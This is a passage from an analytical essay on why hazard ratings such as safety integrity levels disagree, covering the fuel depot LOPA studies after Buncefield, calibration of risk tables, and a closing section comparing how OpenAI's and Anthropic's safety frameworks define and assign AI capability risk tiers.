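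The clustering provides a margin for error. When the calculation requires a function that fails on at most one demand in four, SIL 2 allows the calculation to be wrong by a factor of 25. Chambers and colleagues call the recommendations a good position to take, given the problems they had found in the studies.

But if assessors would have chosen SIL 2 almost regardless of their calculations, the calculations added little. A rule requiring a SIL 2 trip on every such tank would have produced the same result in 11 of the 15 cases, at much less expense. The shared rating also hides differences that a SIL is supposed to show. Among the studies that resulted in SIL 2, the largest gap is about 900 times the smallest. If the calculations are right, some owners are paying for protection they hardly need, while at least one has too little. Otherwise, the studies give no good reason to choose SIL 2 over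 SIL 1 or SIL 3.

### How much of the spread is real

The sites did differ in what they stored and how often they transferred it. Three of the seven studies examined in detail covered kerosene, which is unlikely to form an explosive cloud like the one at Buncefield. Company A received 14 shiploads of ethanol a year, while Company E pumped petrol between its own tanks 960 times a year. More transfers give more chances to overfill a tank, but making about 70 times as many cannot explain a 180,000-fold difference in risk.

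Some of the spread arises because the companies counted safeguards at different stages. Company B's analysts counted every mistake that could start an overfill, about 12 a year. Company A's analysts had already allowed for colleagues' checks when they estimated the starting events, so their total for ethanol was one event in about 4,000 years. The rest of the spread has other causes, because the frequencies across the 15 studies still differ by a factor of about 100,000 after all existing protection is counted.

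Estimates of human error explain much of the remaining disagreement. Before a delivery, someone has to work out how much free space the tank has. Company B put the chance of getting this wrong at 0.048 per delivery. It used HEART, a method that starts from a typical error rate for a type of task and adjusts it for conditions that make mistakes more likely. Company A assumed an error rate of 0.001 for each of two people and multiplied the two rates, which gives one mistake in a million deliveries. Company B's estimate is 48,000 times Company A's. It implies about nine such mistakes a year at Company B, enough that the company might have been able to check the estimate against the depot's records.

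Parts of the reviewers' tables are unreliable too. One entry gives the probability of a death as 10, although the study's other figures show it should be 1. In another row, the accident is more frequent with the safeguards than without them. For three of the seven studies examined in detail, the gap in the appendix differs from the one in the main text.

Company B, one of the three, has a gap of 0.108 in the appendix, just short of requiring SIL 1. That figure includes credit for two alarm systems, but the consultant wanted to replace the second one. Without it, the gap is 0.0026, which requires SIL 2. The reviewers then substituted inputs they considered more realistic and got 0.000125, which requires SIL 3. They concluded that the depot needed at least SIL 2, but also suspected that the original analysts had been too pessimistic about human error.

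Using the main text's figures for all three studies changes the distribution, but the results still vary. Three studies would still show no shortfall, four would need less than SIL 1, three would need SIL 1, four SIL 2 and one SIL 3. The recommendations are also less certain than they appear in the appendix. The appendix lists SIL 1 for Company E, but the main text describes a proposal for SIL 2. The appendix lists SIL 2 for Company F, but that company's study made no recommendation, and the company chose SIL 2 later.

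Chambers and colleagues took the companies' documents at face value, without other knowledge of the sites, and stress that neither they nor HSE endorse the data. The 15 studies are therefore weak evidence about the true risk at any depot, but better evidence of how analysts reach their numbers, because many of the faults are visible in the calculations.

### The errors behind the numbers

The most striking results come from multiplying probabilities that may not be independent. Company D considered the chance that a ship arrives with too much petrol and overfills a tank. Its analysts started with four ship deliveries a year and multiplied by the chances that the ship carries more than its documents state (0.01), that a third party misses this (0.001), that the operator monitoring the transfer misses it (0.75), and that a colleague at the tank misses it (0.001). They then divided by nine because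 only one tank in nine would be affected:

*4 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.75 × 0.001 ÷ 9 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ per year*

This is one event in 300 million years. But both employees rely on the same gauge, so a stuck gauge could mislead them both, as one misled the control room at Buncefield. Dividing by nine is also questionable because it gives the risk from a single tank, and the analysts compared that risk with a target they had not reduced to a single tank's share.

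Other studies treated safeguards as separate even though they shared equipment or people. At Company B, both alarm systems used the same programmable controller. At Company E, the same operator apparently had to respond to both alarms, and the reviewers thought only one alarm should count.

*Double counting* means taking credit for the same fact twice. Company A multiplied by 0.1 because people would seldom be near the tank, and by another 0.1 for the chance of a death, citing the small number of people on site. The second figure should have been the chance that someone already in the danger area dies. If that chance is close to 1, the result was too low by a factor of ten, or one SIL.

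Some companies claimed credits that did not belong in the calculation. Company G divided its risk estimate by ten for staff training and emergency procedures, which the reviewers say a LOPA should not count. Removing only those credits would move its gap from SIL 3 to SIL 4. Company B claimed credit for two vapour and liquid detectors that it had not yet installed. The chance of failing to notice a spill was 0.019 with the detectors and at least 0.75 without them.

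Chambers and colleagues found unsupported generic data in all 15 studies. Analysts copied failure rates and human error rates from the tables of examples in IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, without showing that the values suited their site. Company E took its 0.08 probability that the vapour would ignite from research on blow-outs at offshore platforms. After Buncefield, the reviewers considered this unrealistically low for a large cloud drifting across land. Some of Company B's human error rates came from a worked example in the task group's guidance, which used made-up numbers to demonstrate the method.

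The studies were also unclear about how much risk was tolerable. Most used one in a million per year and applied it to "all risks", without explaining whether this meant one tank, the whole site or everything that could kill a worker. Two companies used the same figure for safety, environmental damage and financial loss. Company F tolerated an accident frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Its guidance apparently intended this figure for accidents killing one to ten people, but its study considered a single death. Using the main text's figures, its gap was 0.22, short of SIL 1. With a target of one in a million, which the reviewers thought might be more suitable, the gap would be 0.007 and the tank would need SIL 2.

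A sensitivity analysis can expose such problems. The analyst changes an uncertain input within a plausible range and checks whether the required level changes. Only one of the 15 studies included this analysis, and it varied a single input, although the check can take less than a minute. For example, one of the three studies without a shortfall calculated a frequency of 8.07 × 10⁻⁷ against a target of 10⁻⁶, assuming that the vapour would ignite with probability 0.6. With the probability of 0.8 assumed in three other studies, the depot's frequency rises to 1.08 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the target.

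The reviewers thought most of the assumed probabilities were too low, but they found a few that were too high, including Company G's estimate that its gauging system would fail every two years. Adding a fixed safety margin to every study would therefore not correct the errors.

### Later studies

Partly in response to this review, regulators and industry published detailed guidance in December 2009 and asked for new studies from the 50 British sites with tanks in scope. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, describe what a regulatory team found in the new studies. Some had better evidence for their numbers than the studies Chambers first saw in 2006, but many of the old errors remained. The paper explains the common errors but doesn't give the number of studies that contained each one.

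In one study, an operator read the gauge and a second operator confirmed the reading by dipping the tank. The analysts gave each check an error probability of 0.001 and multiplied the two to get one in a million. HSE's human-factors experts regard even 0.001 as very low for an operator. They also expect two people who work together to influence each other, so the second check may add little. If it adds nothing, the true figure is 1,000 times the claimed one, a difference of three SILs where this operator error is the main cause of overfills.

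One engineer told the regulators that his company had always used the error probabilities it had on record, but he did not know where they came from. Using such numbers consistently would make a company's studies agree with one another without making any of them more accurate. No team listed a human-factors specialist among its members, although operators' mistakes affect nearly every part of the calculation.

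Similar weaknesses appear outside fuel storage. King (2015), in *LOPA*, calls the quality of such assessments "highly variable" and quotes anonymised extracts from real ones. In one, the team assumed that operators would fail to respond to a high-temperature alarm one time in ten. King found that the plant's manual told operators to check several valves and flows but did not tell them to stop the heating. The manual also described the consequence of ignoring the alarm as small and commercial, although the LOPA team had estimated up to 16 deaths. Operators also had only a few minutes to act. King concludes that a failure probability of 1 would be more reasonable, which raises the SIL required of the remaining protection by one.

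An inspector could not have found that error from the LOPA worksheet alone. LOPA's written record lets reviewers challenge each number, as Torres-Echeverria argues, but someone still has to check it against the plant.

### The same plant and the same scenarios

The fuel depots differed from one another, so it is hard to separate disagreement between analysts from differences between sites. Schmidt and Herbig (2019), in *PHAs at Identical Plants*, came closer to a fair test by studying two industrial processes that each ran at several sites. They compared the sites' hazard and operability studies, in which a team works through a plant's design and asks what could go wrong at each point.

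A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in every site's study. This disagreement arises before anyone chooses a SIL. A missed hazard is harder for a reviewer to catch than one rated too leniently, because there is no rating to question. The Nordic experiment and the driverless pod workshop could not detect this kind of disagreement because the organisers supplied the hazards.

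Schmidt and Herbig attribute the different results partly to the teams' different methods and judgements of likelihood and consequences. They also acknowledge that nominally identical plants are rarely identical, so a hazard that only one team listed may have existed only at that team's plant. Even so, they reject the idea that hazard studies are objective in the sense that different teams studying the same process will get the same results. They value such a study for the discipline it imposes on the team and for its record of the team's judgements.

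*Risk Graphs and LOPA Viewed through a Lens of Application* (2018) describes another project, in which analysts assessed nearly 100 hazard scenarios with both a risk graph and LOPA, after calibrating both to the same risk criteria. The two methods still gave different results in some cases, so the shared criteria did not make them interchangeable. The project used only one set of scenarios and one pair of calibrated tools, so it cannot show how often the methods would disagree elsewhere.

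Part of the reason is rounding. In the process-industry risk graph that Torres-Echeverria reproduces, analysts rate how often people are in the danger area as either less than 10 percent of the time or at least 10 percent. Someone who is there 11 percent of the time gets the same rating as someone who never leaves. LOPA can use the actual percentage, and going from 11 to 100 percent changes the result by almost a whole SIL.

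The methods also require different inputs. The risk graph requires an estimate of how often the new safety function would have to act. In the earlier petrol tank example, the trip would have to act once in a hundred years, because the gauge sticks once in ten years and the operator misses one alarm in ten. A team that uses the gauge's failure rate instead will overstate the demand tenfold and specify a SIL one level too high. In LOPA, the team enters the two figures separately, and the calculation combines them.

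According to the literature Torres-Echeverria reviewed, risk graphs tend to give higher SILs than LOPA. Each additional level can cost tens of thousands of dollars per safety function, so some companies use the graph to screen a long list of functions and then apply LOPA to those that appear to need a SIL. This screening is safe only if the graph errs on the strict side. Torres-Echeverria warns that analysts have to verify this for their own graph, because they would never apply LOPA to a function they had wrongly screened out.

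## Why ratings differ and how calibration helps

Two analysts may assign different levels to the same hazard because they have different assumptions about the machine and its use, interpret the same word differently, or accept different amounts of risk. Each cause needs a different fix. For example, a more precise definition of "frequent" won't resolve a disagreement about whether anyone stands under a machine's boom. Companies that tolerate different accident rates will also need more than a full description of the boom to agree on a level.

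### Where the disagreement comes from

Every written description leaves gaps, and analysts fill them from experience. Khastgir and colleagues shortened their rules to fit the driverless pod workshop. They left out factors such as whether a collision was head-on or from the side, so the specialists supplied those details themselves. One group also reported that colleagues from different cultures understood severity and exposure differently.

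Some scales are hard to apply even when everyone pictures the same event. ISO 26262 defines controllability by the share of drivers who can usually avoid the harm: at least 99 percent for C1, at least 90 percent for C2, and less than 90 percent for C3. But an analyst cannot look up that share for a fault that no driver has experienced. Avoidability was also the least stable input in the Nordic study. When assessors rated the nine robot hazards with both methods, their average severity and frequency ratings ranked the hazards in nearly the same order under each method, with rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.92. For avoidability, the correlation was only 0.43, which could easily be chance. Malm and colleagues suspect that the definitions of frequency and avoidance are unclear.

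Ratings also differ because organizations tolerate different amounts of risk, even when they agree on facts and wording. One fuel company accepted a frequency of overfill accidents 30 times as high as most others did, so it could have agreed with them on every input and still needed a lower safety integrity level.

It is harder to establish that the assessors avoid extreme ratings. Malm and colleagues point to the work-machine cases, where the sum of the three IEC 62061 probability scores most often fell in the middle column of the matrix. This is weak evidence, because more combinations of scores produce a middling total. An assessor who picked the three scores at random would land in that column 43 percent of the time, and the real assessors landed there 45 percent of the time. The ISO 13849-1 risk graph has a similar slant, since only one of its eight paths leads to PL e and none leads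 to "no requirement". The design of the tables may therefore explain the shortage of extreme results as much as the assessors' judgment does.

For severity, assessors had the opposite habit and gave the top score to most of the work-machine hazards. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, describe the same habit in chemical plants. Bridges and Dowell were principal authors of the first LOPA textbook, and all three work for a safety consultancy. They report that teams often assume a vessel will burst once the pressure passes its relief valve's set point. Manufacturers test vessels at 130 or 150 percent of that pressure, and a burst is unlikely below three or four times the permitted working pressure. Some companies now rate leaks and bursts as separate scenarios.

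Cost can also influence a rating, as in carmakers' preference for lower ASILs. Practitioners in the Nordic survey estimated that turning an ordinary control system into a safety system adds about 120 percent to its cost. According to Bridges and colleagues, some LOPA analysts "cook" a result that misses the target by adding conditional modifiers, such as a low chance that anyone is nearby, even where these do not apply. But the evidence that cost changes ratings is only testimony from experienced people. An experiment could test it by asking two groups to rate the same hazard and telling only one of them what each level would cost.

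### Fitting the table to a tolerable risk

People use "calibration" for three tasks: fitting a rating table to a tolerable risk, getting raters to use the table in the same way, and checking the ratings against what happens later. An organisation can do one well and neglect the others.

For the first job, someone assigns a range of numbers to each class, multiplies the ranges along a path through the table, and checks whether the resulting level keeps the risk tolerable. ISO 25119, the farm machinery standard, is a useful example because two of its scales already have numbers. Suppose a tractor can lose its steering and kill a bystander, which is severity class S3. People are in its way for 1 to 10 percent of its operating time (E3), and the chance that nobody manages to prevent the harm is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 (C2). For S3, E3 and C2, the table gives level c.

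Suppose also that the owner tolerates one death in 100,000 years from this fault and runs the tractor for 1,000 hours a year. That allows one death in 100 million hours. If every collision is fatal, the steering may fail at this rate:

*permitted failure rate = tolerable death rate ÷ (exposure × chance that nobody prevents the harm)*

The answer depends on where the tractor falls within its two classes:

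| Position within the classes | Exposure | Chance that nobody prevents the harm | Permitted dangerous failures per hour | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild end | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Middle | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 |
| Severe end | 10% | 10% | 1 in 1 million | SIL 2 |

If level c permits the same failure rates as PL c, which falls within SIL 1, the table is right for a tractor in the middle of the range, one level too lenient at the severe end, and stricter than necessary at the mild end. An owner who wants the table to be safe for every tractor in the cell should change c to d, accept the extra cost for the milder cases, and then repeat the calculation for the other paths.

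Malm and colleagues did something different with the IEC 62061 matrix. They left all the analysts' ratings as they were and changed some of the matrix's cells to bring its results closer to those of ISO 13849-1:

| Result | Original IEC 62061 matrix | Altered matrix | ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SIL | 18% | 8% | 8% |
| SIL 1 | 13% | 43% | 42% |
| SIL 2 | 54% | 34% | 41% |
| SIL 3 | 14% | 14% | 9% |

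Most of the difference between the two methods came from one change to the matrix. For hazards with the top severity score and a probability total of 7 or less, the altered matrix gives SIL 1 instead of SIL 2. This change alone lowered about 19 percent of all ratings. More analyst training would not have removed this part of the difference.

The exercise does not show that the altered matrix is more accurate. The researchers fitted it to another table's results, not to accident data, and tested it on the same ratings that had guided their changes. Matching totals don't mean that the two methods now agree on the same hazards. For the 19 percent of ratings that moved down, the altered matrix permits ten times as many failures. This saves money if the original matrix was too cautious, but removes needed protection if the original was correct. The best outside support for the change is that the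 machine standards suggest a level equivalent to SIL 1 for five of the nine work-machine cases.

Malm and colleagues also propose starting from a default level for each type of hazard and adjusting it up or down based on the ratings. This would use what an industry already knows about its machines, but they have not tested the idea.

### Getting raters to use the table in the same way

Organisations can align their raters through training, worked examples and rules. Khastgir and colleagues cite a study of HFACS, a scheme for classifying the human errors behind accidents, in which training made analysts more consistent. Significant differences remained, even when the same person rated the same case at different times. After the pod workshop, participants asked for example cases and more context, which the organisers planned to provide.

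Rules go further, because they take some judgements away from the analyst. The most detailed case is the guidance that regulators, fuel companies and trade unions wrote together after the Buncefield explosion, the Health and Safety Executive's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). It includes a long appendix on using LOPA for an overfilled tank, which fixes several matters that companies had previously decided for themselves:

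| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who would die in an explosion? | Everyone within 250 metres of the tank, except in buildings designed to withstand such a blast. From 250 to 400 metres, death is unlikely. Farther away, the chance is zero for a typical population. |
| How much risk from one tank is broadly acceptable? | Less than 1 in 100,000 a year for one death, 1 in a million for 2 to 10 deaths, and 1 in 10 million for 11 to 50 deaths. |
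| How dependable is an ordinary control system? | No better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, even if the site's own records look better. |
| How much can an alarm from that system reduce the risk? | Tenfold at most. |
| When does a safeguard count as a layer? | Only if it can prevent the accident by itself, is independent of the initiating event and the other layers, and is open to audit. |

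These rules address errors in the early depot studies. For example, a second level sensor with its own alarm no longer counts as a layer unless someone or something can stop the flow in time. The guidance also makes a fully automatic SIL 1 trip the benchmark for large petrol tanks, which limits how much protection an operator can leave out on the basis of an optimistic calculation.

The group gave no standard values for conditional modifiers, such as the chance of ignition, because its members had seen analysts copy published values and ignore the accompanying warnings. In its guidance, the group instead listed factors to consider, including the size of the cloud, the slope of the ground and nearby vehicles, and asked for a written justification. This approach acknowledges the uncertainty, but two careful teams can still choose different numbers.

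Bridges and colleagues would close that gap by dropping conditional modifiers, which means setting each one to 1. They report that in actual catastrophes, estimates below 1 for the chance that someone is present have usually proved wrong, often because the people there triggered the accident. In one case, two whole shifts of operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers had gathered around a problem at the changeover. Dropping the modifiers would make analysts' estimates more similar, but it would overstate many risks. For instance, an explosion like Buncefield may need calm weather, and treating every night as calm could multiply the calculated risk more than thirtyfold.

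Their other complaints show that a written rule can achieve little on its own. Analysts still take failure probabilities from a list without checking that their own equipment performs that well, and plants do not always maintain the equipment well enough to keep the listed value. Most of the companies they work with have no programme for testing whether operators respond to critical alarms. Companies also use LOPA far more widely than its originators intended, which was for 1 to 5 percent of the scenarios a hazard study uncovers. Some clients insist on it for all of them.

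### Checking ratings against what happens later

The most convincing calibration would compare ratings with accidents. Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with outcomes because it rains often, but serious accidents are usually too rare for this. Suppose 500 petrol tanks each have a true accident rate of one per million years. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher, their owners would need about three million tank-years without an accident, which would take 6,000 years. Thirty years without an accident at any of the tanks would be almost as likely if the true rate were ten times higher.

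Where enough experience exists, comparing calculated risks with actual failures can reveal large errors. Bridges and colleagues look at nuclear power stations, whose owners had to calculate a risk of about one core meltdown in a million reactor-years to get a licence. They compare this with five published meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, or one in 1,800. They count three more in countries without open reporting, which outsiders cannot verify. The comparison also mixes reactors of very different designs, so the size of the error is uncertain. But if the calculated figure had been right for all of them, the chance of even one meltdown in 9,000 reactor-years would have been less than 1 percent.

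Bridges and colleagues conclude that a calculated risk below 1 in 10,000 a year is meaningless, because shared human errors in running and maintaining a plant probably outweigh everything else below that level. They also doubt that errors in the separate factors cancel out, since the same managers are responsible for all the equipment. If poor maintenance makes each of three layers twice as likely to fail as the analyst assumed, accidents will be eight times as frequent as calculated. They still trust LOPA for comparing ways of reducing a risk, which is a much less demanding use than deciding whether a tank meets a target of one in a million.

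Analysts can check the inputs much sooner than the final result. Plants often have shut-off valves on either side of a relief valve, and a worker may leave one closed by mistake. Several companies shared their records while Bridges and others were writing a guideline book. In about 1 to 4 percent of cases, workers had left a shut-off valve closed despite a tag marking it as sealed open. The relief valves had a failure probability of 0.1 to 2 percent. The book's committee therefore set the failure probability of the whole arrangement at 0.1, or 10 percent, unless a plant proves through independent audits that its workers do better or installs a more reliable arrangement. If the relief valve in the earlier batch reactor example had such shut-off valves, its failure probability would rise from 0.01 to 0.1, increasing the calculated accident frequency tenfold.

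This check needed records of valve positions, not explosions. Plants could collect similar records on stuck gauges, missed alarms and deliveries to the wrong tank, but underreporting is an obstacle. Bridges and colleagues think a plant should record 20 to 100 near misses for every accident that causes a loss, but they estimate that industry actually records about two.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

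If accidents are too rare to check the ratings, an organisation may judge its rules by whether analysts agree, which is dangerous because analysts can agree and still be wrong. Khastgir and colleagues cite a review of quantitative risk analyses by Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, who argued that making everyone use the same method would make their results more similar without ensuring that they are accurate.

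Raters who follow the same rules can agree on a wrong rating, and the pod workshop's rules appear to contain an example. Suppose the pod is moving at less than 11 kilometres an hour, is more than 6 metres from an obstacle, and can brake hard. If a collision is one to two seconds away, the rules give C0, the most controllable class. If it is more than two seconds away, they give C1, so a collision is rated harder to avoid when there is more time to avoid it. This looks like a mistake, but two teams that followed the rules exactly would agree. The organisers had told participants not to question whether the rules were valid. They planned to check validity later, but also to keep revising the rules until the ratings fully converged, which would not necessarily correct a mistake like this one.

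A rule from the LOPA textbook causes a more serious error. The textbook's worksheet considers one initiating event at a time, and some analysts base the required level on the worst one. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, applies this rule to a petrol tank that receives 50 shiploads a year, using values typical of studies that companies had submitted to the British regulator. The target is one accident in 10 million years:

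| What starts the overfill | Accidents per million years with existing safeguards | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge sticks or reads low | 3.3 | SIL 1 |
| Staff open the valves to the wrong tank | 6.0 | SIL 1 |
| Staff miscalculate the free space | 6.0 | SIL 1 |
| The ship delivers too much | 6.0 | SIL 1 |
| The tank's inlet valve fails to close | 0.7 | None |
| All five together | 21.9 | SIL 2 |

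The tank can overflow for any of these reasons, so the owner has to add their frequencies. A new trip may then fail on at most one demand in 219, whereas counting only the worst cause would allow one in 60. A hundred analysts who counted only the worst cause would all wrongly choose SIL 1. The post-Buncefield guidance requires analysts to add the frequencies of all the causes, but Chambers, who helped write it, has seen many studies that considered only one.

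The 2005 Buncefield explosion exposed a mistake that most of the profession shared. Before it, analysts would have expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause a fire in or near the walled area around it, with perhaps one death on the site. Few would have predicted a huge explosion. Teams that rated the hazard independently would probably have agreed on the severity, which would have made the low rating look more reliable.

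The objection is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that disagreement is better. When every analyst uses a private method, nobody can find all the errors, and each correction reaches only one study. With a shared rule, a critic can find the error in one place, as Chambers did with the textbook's worksheet, and one revision corrects every later study. The drawback is that a rule that is mistakenly lenient leaves every site underprotected, whereas varied ratings give some sites more protection than they need. Anyone who writes such a rule should therefore make it slightly strict and test its results separately from its consistency. Analysts should also record their own judgement before they apply the rule. If experienced people keep disagreeing with it in the same direction, the rule needs review.

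### Sensitivity analysis, second teams and fuzzy scores

Sensitivity analysis is the easiest safeguard, and the Health and Safety Executive calls for it in its guidance. Chambers's tank example assumes that people make each of the three human errors once in 200 deliveries, and on that assumption the tank needs SIL 2. At the rate of one in 1,000 that some depots claimed for their operators, it needs only SIL 1. The SIL 2 rating could also be too low, because it gives credit for a field operator who checks the level and, if it is too high, sets off the tank's existing automatic trip. That trip already counts as a separate layer of protection, and if its valve jams, both layers fail. Without any credit for the operator's check, the tank needs SIL 3.

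Two plausible changes therefore produce any level from SIL 1 to SIL 3. An honest report gives this range and names the assumptions behind it, so the owner knows what to investigate first. But sensitivity analysis only varies what is already in the calculation, so before Buncefield it would not have revealed the risk of the explosion there.

A second team is more likely than the first to notice what the first left out. Khastgir and colleagues discuss having two teams assess the same hazards independently, with the second checking the first's assumptions, but reject the idea as impractical for carmakers because of the time and staff required. The Nordic survey suggests that the cost may be bearable, at least for machinery. Respondents estimated that risk assessment takes about 5 percent of design resources on average, while moving a control system from SIL 1 to SIL 2 adds about 80 percent to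 its cost. A second assessment would pay for itself even if it only occasionally prevented an unnecessary move to a higher level. A company could limit it to hazards near a boundary between levels and a random sample of the rest. The second team should write down how it thinks the accident would happen before seeing the first team's account, and some of its members should come from elsewhere, because colleagues with the same training tend to make the same assumptions.

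Fuzzy logic addresses a narrower problem, the sharp cut-offs between the classes of a risk graph. A fuzzy method lets a case near a cut-off belong partly to each class and blends the results, so a small change in the input no longer moves the rating by a whole level. This helps when analysts broadly agree on the facts but fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. It does not help when they picture different accidents. Somebody still has to decide how the classes overlap and what each combination means. Those choices assume a level of tolerable risk, as the cells of an ordinary table do, but they are harder for a reviewer to see. The final score may also have decimals that the inputs cannot support. For most purposes, an ordinary table with a stated range is easier to check.

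### Whether better ratings are worth the effort

ISO/TR 14121-2, a technical report on risk assessment for machinery, states that risk assessments "are not scientific exercises" and that resources are better spent on reducing risks than on perfecting the ratings. Malm and colleagues quote this view but argue that it is often worth getting the level right, because a wrong rating can lead to a dangerous or expensive solution.

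Both positions are reasonable, for different hazards. If a guard costs little and every plausible rating calls for one, the owner should fit it without further debate over the rating. Bridges and colleagues similarly see no need to repeat a LOPA each time for hazards that an established standard already covers, such as those of a packaged boiler. Further analysis is worthwhile when the plausible ratings lead to different decisions and the difference is expensive or dangerous. Chambers's tank, with its range from SIL 1 to SIL 3, is such a case. Even there, the most useful step may be to give the field operator a separate valve, which would reduce the risk and settle part of the disagreement about the rating.

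## How frontier AI developers assign risk tiers

A frontier AI developer assigns a tier by checking whether evidence of a model's abilities matches a written description of a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. This resembles choosing a required safety integrity level for the petrol tank's trip, except that no outside committee supplies the table. Each company writes its own descriptions, runs most of the tests, judges the results and decides how to respond.

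### OpenAI's rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harms and sets two thresholds for each:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training real help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering of a threat without human help |
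| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on fairly well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

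OpenAI assigns tiers only to capabilities it has decided to track. To be tracked, a capability must pose a harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. In April 2025, the company removed persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these criteria. It also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study them fully outside classified settings. The hazard studies at identical chemical plants showed how much teams can differ at this stage, before any rating begins.

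The rating starts with automated tests. Each has an *indicative threshold*, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a tier. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. The scores alone do not determine the rating, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests are.

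The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group, although the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members. By comparison, IEC 61508 calls for an independent organisation to assess a SIL 4 function.

A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, as well as security controls during development. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development too. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objects that the passages on safeguards generally leave out how much assurance the company must have. The framework therefore uses "sufficiently" where LOPA would use a numerical tolerable frequency.

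If a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. The owner of a petrol tank could hardly justify a weaker safety trip on the grounds that a neighbouring depot has one. The argument has more force for AI, because an attacker whom one company turns away can try another company's model.

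### Anthropic's rule

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of known types. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. The third covers AI systems that are trusted and capable enough to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The fourth covers models that automate the work of large research teams, though for now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

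Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because it thinks the field is changing too quickly. Instead, its experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the models' capabilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and discusses whether the company has crossed any threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their case relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve it.

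Outside review is compulsory when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the published version omits information that a safety researcher would need.

Crossing a threshold does not trigger a fixed list of safeguards. The policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do by itself and, separately, a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Earlier versions tied capabilities to safeguards more tightly, through the AI Safety Levels, or ASLs:

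| Version | Change in how tiers work |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | ASLs grade both models and safeguards. |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | ASLs grade safeguards only, and separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs stricter ones. Anthropic replaces tests fixed in advance with a case that the model is far enough below the threshold. |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Anthropic drops its promise to define the tests for the next level before building models at the current one, since capability thresholds do not fall into natural levels. |
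| 3.0 (February 2026) | Anthropic stops defining ASLs for future models and keeps the term for safeguards already in place. |
| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | Anthropic rewrites the research-automation threshold twice and the threshold for new weapons once. |

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It also doubted that a single company could implement the safeguards it had sketched for the highest levels. For example, it cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but felt this would defeat the policy's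 purpose.

These are good reasons to change the policy. Controls that nobody can implement don't protect anyone, and a threshold is of little use if the company's own staff can't tell whether a model has crossed it. But the change makes it harder to hold the company to account. Outsiders can check what a company has done against a fixed list, but they have to judge how good an argument is, and competent people may disagree about that.

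### Thresholds that depend on wording

Version 3.0 described the research-automation threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. The two can differ widely, because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. Version 3.1 defined the threshold by the speed at which capabilities improve.

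In the current policy's worked example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Twice the normal rate means making two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. An assessor who instead doubled the ninefold gain would expect 18-fold and set the threshold far too low.

In July 2026, version 3.4 also settled whether a model crosses the threshold if it speeds up research but other factors cancel the gain. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research while a chip shortage halves it, so that progress continues at its usual speed. Before this version, one assessor could have said that the model had crossed the threshold because progress was twice as fast as it would be without AI, while another could have said that it had not because progress had not sped up. They could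 have assigned different tiers despite agreeing on every fact. Anthropic chose the second interpretation because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's highest research tiers are also not equivalent, so the same model can reach one and not the other. Suppose a model makes AI progress three times as fast as in 2024, and that the 2024 pace was the fastest ever sustained without much help from AI. The model would cross Anthropic's threshold, which requires a doubling, but would not meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical, which requires a fivefold increase. OpenAI would still count the model as Critical if it were a superhuman research agent, regardless of speed.

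### What the tiers leave out

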